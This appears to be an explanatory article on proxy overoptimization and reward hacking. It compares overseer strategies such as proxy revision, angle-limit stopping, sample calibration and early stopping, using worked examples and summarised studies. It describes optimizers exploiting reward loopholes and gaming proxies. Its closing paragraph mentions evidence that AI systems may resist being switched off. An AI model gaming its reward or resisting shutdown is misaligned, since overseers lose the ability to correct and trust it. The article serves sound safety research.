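An overseer can stop optimization close to the turning point, but only with information that the proxy doesn't contain. The named and omitted attributes have equal sensitivities at that point, and the proxy keeps rising past it. In the department with 100 hours and a true utility of √x + √y, the turning point is at 50 hours of production. If true utility were √x + 2√y, it would be at 20 hours, but the publication count for any given number of production hours would be the same. A rule based only on the count therefore can't stop optimization at the right point in both cases.

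Waiting for the proxy to level off can mean stopping too late, after true utility has started to fall. *Critical-State RL* (2026) gives a toy example in which the proxy is 1 − e^(−θ), where θ measures how far training has gone, and true utility is the proxy minus 0.15θ. True utility peaks at 0.565 after 10 steps and falls to 0.449 by step 60, while the proxy rises from 0.847 to 0.969. A stopping rule applied to slightly noisy scores ended training at step 9 on average when it tracked true utility, and at step 19 when it tracked the proxy.

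At the later stop, true utility was only about 3% below its peak, because small overshoots reduce it very little. But the size of the loss depends on c, which doesn't appear in the proxy. With c = 0.45, true utility peaks at step 2, and by step 19 it is about −0.2, below its starting value of zero.

The main proposals differ in what the overseer has to know.

| What the overseer does | Information needed besides the proxy | Result if the information is right |
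|---|---|---|
| Holds omitted attributes fixed | What they are and how to protect them | True utility never falls |
| Revises the proxy regularly | Which attributes are most and least sensitive | True utility rises in each round |
| Stops at an angle limit | How far the proxy and true reward can differ in direction | No fall, but often a large sacrifice |
| Calibrates on a sample | True scores for a sample of outcomes | A stop near the peak |
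| Stops when things get worse | Whether true utility is rising or falling | An overshoot that grows with any delay |

### Holding the omitted attributes fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first consider an optimizer that can't change the omitted attributes. In their Proposition 2, the proxy is true utility with every omitted attribute fixed at its starting level. Since those attributes stay at that level, the proxy equals true utility in every state the optimizer can reach, and there is no turning point.

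This restriction works perfectly in the department that started with 10 hours of production, 40 of improvement and 50 wasted. The optimizer puts the wasted hours into production and has to stop at 60, exactly where true utility peaked on that path. The perfectionist department, with 10 hours of production and 90 of improvement, has no wasted hours, so its head couldn't move any and would miss the whole gain of 1.49. The restriction blocks good trade-offs between named and omitted attributes as well as bad ones.

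It is also hard to enforce, because the overseer has to protect attributes that nobody has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that early research instead tried to limit changes to the overall state of the world, and they expect this to remain hard to do robustly.

### Revising the proxy

Their other approach lets the overseer intervene at regular intervals. Each time, the overseer looks at what has happened so far and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the optimizer off.

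Proposition 3 shows that this doesn't help if the optimizer is free to waste resources. Suppose the optimizer raises a named attribute at a tiny rate ε and lowers an omitted one at the rate 1/ε. The proxy rises, but true utility falls over any interval, however short, if ε is small enough. The best result the overseer can guarantee is no change, by switching the optimizer off immediately. A speed limit alone wouldn't help, because the optimizer could still lower quality at the maximum speed while adding almost nothing to the publication count.

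Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient optimizer, which wastes no resources. Their Theorem 3 shows that, for such an optimizer, raising a proxy that includes the most sensitive attributes also raises true utility near the starting state. Proposition 4 turns this local guarantee into a procedure. If the optimizer changes the world at a rate below ε and the overseer intervenes every δ units of time, the world moves by less than εδ in that time. As long as the guarantee holds over that distance, true utility rises between interventions.

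Suppose the department divides 100 hours among producing papers, improving them and teaching, and true utility is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts. It starts with 10, 20 and 70 hours, which gives a true utility of 16.00. An hour spent on any activity uses the same share of the budget, so true utility is most sensitive to the activity with the fewest hours.

If the proxy can include only one attribute, the overseer chooses production. The optimizer is efficient but free to choose where the hours come from. In the worst case it takes them from improvement, where an hour is worth more at the margin than in teaching. After it moves 4 hours, production has 14, improvement 16 and teaching 70, and true utility is 16.11. In the second round, true utility is still most sensitive to production, but only slightly more than to improvement. Moving another 4 hours changes the division to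 18, 12 and 70, and true utility falls to 16.07.

The overseer should have intervened after one hour of the second round, when production and improvement each had 15 hours and teaching had 70. Production and improvement are then equally sensitive, so no single-attribute proxy is guaranteed to help, although teaching still has far too many hours. With two named attributes, the guarantee would last until all three sensitivities were equal. This happens at the best division, which gives each activity a third of the time and has a true utility of 17.32.

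Proposition 5 combines both approaches. In each round, the proxy includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the optimizer must hold the others fixed. In the first round, the overseer puts production and teaching in the proxy and holds improvement at 20 hours. The optimizer divides the other 80 hours equally between production and teaching. Improvement is now the most sensitive attribute, so in the second round the overseer pairs it with production and holds teaching at 40 hours.

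| | Producing | Improving | Teaching | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 20 | 70 | 16.00 |
| After round 1 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 17.12 |
| After round 2 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 17.28 |
| Best division | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 17.32 |

Two rounds achieve 97% of the possible gain. Without the restriction on improvement, the first round's proxy would have led to 50, 0 and 50 hours and a true utility of 14.14, lower than at the start.

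Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argue that this procedure always converges to the best state, but their proof doesn't account for attributes that are already at their minimum. Suppose an hour of teaching is worth only 0.01 and the department starts with 10 hours of production, 90 of improvement and 0 of teaching. The rule pairs production with teaching, but there are no teaching hours to move, so the allocation doesn't change. True utility stays at 12.65, although dividing the time equally between production and improvement would give 14.14. The overseer can avoid this by choosing the least sensitive attribute that is still above its minimum.

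Neth objects that an overseer who could measure every attribute and its sensitivity would hardly need a proxy. This is only partly right, because people can rank sensitivities just by saying where they would rather spend one more hour, which is much easier than writing down true utility for every possible state. But they can't rank an attribute they haven't thought of, and the optimizer also needs to know how the two paired attributes trade off, unless it moves in very small steps.

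### Stopping at an angle limit

Karwowski and colleagues replace this detailed knowledge with a single number. In their linear model, the proxy and the true reward are directions in the space of possible behaviors, and the overseer supplies an upper bound, θ, on the angle between them.

Suppose the agent is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. The true reward could point up to θ further away, so it is certain to rise only if φ + θ is less than 90 degrees. This is the same as requiring

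proxy gained per unit of distance > sin θ × length of the proxy vector

The agent stops as soon as this fails. It can calculate both sides from the proxy, its own behavior and θ.

In the earlier three-room example, the angle between the proxy and the true reward is 41 degrees. At first, the agent moves straight in the proxy's direction and gains 0.75 per unit of distance, which is above the limit of 0.49. Once no time is left in the worthless room, the agent can only move time from room B to room A. The gain then drops to 0.14, so the agent stops at the peak of 0.72. If the overseer had set θ below about 11 degrees, the agent would have continued to the end state and lost everything it had gained.

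The rule can also stop too early. If the true rewards for rooms A, B and C were 1, 0.3 and 0, they would be 32 degrees from the proxy, so a bound of 41 degrees would still be correct. The agent would stop at the same point, with a true utility of 0.69, although continuing would have raised it to 1.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that, on a path with diminishing proxy gains, this stopping point gives the best worst-case result across all the true rewards the bound allows. In their simulated worlds, the rule prevented a drop in true utility in every test where it had a correct bound, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. Without early stopping, true utility rose and then fell in only about a fifth of their cases, so the rule often lost reward when there was no drop to prevent. They recommend it when avoiding a drop is essential,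 and suggest that similar calculations could show when an agent needs more information about the true reward.

An overseer can limit how far an agent moves instead of deciding when it stops. Marklund and colleagues mention both methods and show that limited optimization pressure can help, but they don't show how to find the right level.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a limit from an assumed correlation, r, between the proxy and the true reward. The correlation applies to the situations that a trusted reference policy encounters. Their agent prepares for the worst true reward that is consistent with r, which means maximizing

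r × (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) × (sideways change)

Sideways change is the part of the change in behavior that doesn't raise the proxy. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, so the geometry is much the same as in the stopping rule. With r = 0.7, a unit of sideways change subtracts about as much from the score as a unit of proxy gain adds. Liu and colleagues prove that this score, in standardized units, never exceeds the true improvement over the reference policy. The proof requires the assumed correlation to be correct and the agent to stay within situations that the reference policy also encounters.

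In one test by Liu and colleagues, a simulated pandemic, the proxy omits an attribute of the true reward. It covers infections and restrictions but not political cost, which the true reward weights the same as infections. They evaluated the trained agents on 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations with the proxy. Over a wide range of correlations, their agent had a higher average reward and a lower variance than one trained with an earlier penalty for departing from the reference policy.

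A second version of their method assumes that the designer knows every relevant feature. Its worst-case performance fell when the evaluation included features missing from training, whereas the version without this assumption was hardly affected. Both versions need a value for r, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the best value. They tried several and kept the one with the best worst-case result.

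### Calibrating on a sample

If someone can score a sample of outcomes on true utility, the peak can be estimated directly. Khalaf and colleagues do this for best-of-n sampling with an algorithm called HedgeTune. It converts the proxy scores of the sampled answers to percentiles and uses the true scores to estimate r(u), the average true utility at percentile u. It then solves

∫₀¹ r(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

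for n and rounds the result. The left side is the slope of expected true utility as n grows. In the simplified example where the proxy overrated the top 5% of answers, the solution is about 5.9, which matches the turning point of six answers found earlier.

HedgeTune also works for a softer method that chooses randomly among the n answers, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × proxy score). The proxy has no influence when λ is zero, and the method approaches best-of-n as λ grows. The best λ is the one at which true utility and proxy percentile are uncorrelated among the chosen answers.

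In Khalaf and colleagues' synthetic test, the proxy misjudged only the top 5% of answers. Starting at around 50 answers, the tuned soft method achieved about 10% higher expected true utility than plain best-of-n. Tuning also avoided the decline in true utility with trained proxies. When a proxy disagreed with true utility throughout, the best setting was to ignore the proxy.

A point with zero slope isn't always a peak. In the earlier example, expected true utility turns more than once, and the equation has a solution near n = 5, where true utility is at a low point. It is safer to use the same sample to calculate expected true utility for every n and pick the n that gives the highest value.

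The sample also has to include enough high-scoring answers. With n = 100, most of the selected answers come from the top 1%, and a sample of 200 contains only about two of those. The calibration stays valid for the same model and similar prompts because best-of-n doesn't change the model. During training the model does change, so true scores collected early on may be a poor guide to those of later answers.

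### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's own suggestion, "chill optimization", requires the least information, because the overseer only has to know whether true utility is rising or falling. When it starts to fall, the overseer stops the optimization, tries to construct a better proxy and begins again. This may never reach the best state, and if true utility falls from the first step, it leaves people slightly worse off.

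One of Neth's objections is that the effects may be delayed. Suppose the department with true utility √x + √y moves 10 hours a year into production, and a fall in research success shows up two years late. The head stops at 70 hours instead of 50 and loses 0.30 of the 1.49 gained. With a delay of four years, the head stops at 90 hours and loses the whole gain. Moving only 5 hours a year with the same four-year delay would bring the stopping point back to 70, so slower optimization reduces the loss from a long delay.

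Noticing a decline late matters less when the overseer can reverse it. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to an earlier copy and lose only computing time. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses these copies in a rule that ends a training run after two consecutive falls in an outside evaluation score and keeps the best saved copy.

In the simulations, 98% of the runs this rule stopped were declining. It caught 99% of the declining runs and stopped only 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rule that stopped runs when the training loss leveled off missed more than 60% of the declining runs and stopped a quarter of the healthy ones, because the loss levels off in both kinds of run.

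The rule depends on accurate and frequent evaluations. When the noise was about as large as the smaller declines, the rule caught only 70% of the declining runs, and 19% of the runs it stopped were healthy. Evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing time, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%. Zhang and colleagues also generated the training curves themselves, and each one either rose steadily or peaked once and then fell. Real runs may dip and recover, and the rule could stop such runs too soon.

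*SimHack* (2026) tries to predict, before a training run begins, the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts will exploit a loophole in the reward. It bases the prediction on a few reference runs. In later runs, using these predictions to choose training material delayed the exploitation and improved performance on the task itself. True utility may peak well before the predicted step, though, which would make the prediction a late estimate of the turning point.

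Neth also points out that true utility can fall for reasons unrelated to the proxy. A funding cut could make the department's research worse while the publication target was still helping, and a strong new hire could hide the damage the target was doing. Comparing the department with similar ones that have no target would help separate the target's effect from these other causes.

Some attributes have no good measure. An outside score that leaves out the same attribute as the proxy won't show the decline in true utility, and a faulty score can itself cause harm. In one incident Wahi describes, corrupted labels led to the removal of correct compliance rules.

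Finally, the overseer must be able to stop the optimizer. Public bodies may have legal or institutional reasons to keep pursuing a failing target, and an AI system might resist being switched off. Neth cites some evidence of such resistance in current language models, though it is unclear how much is role-play. Neth still thinks this problem is easier to solve than constructing the best proxy for every state.
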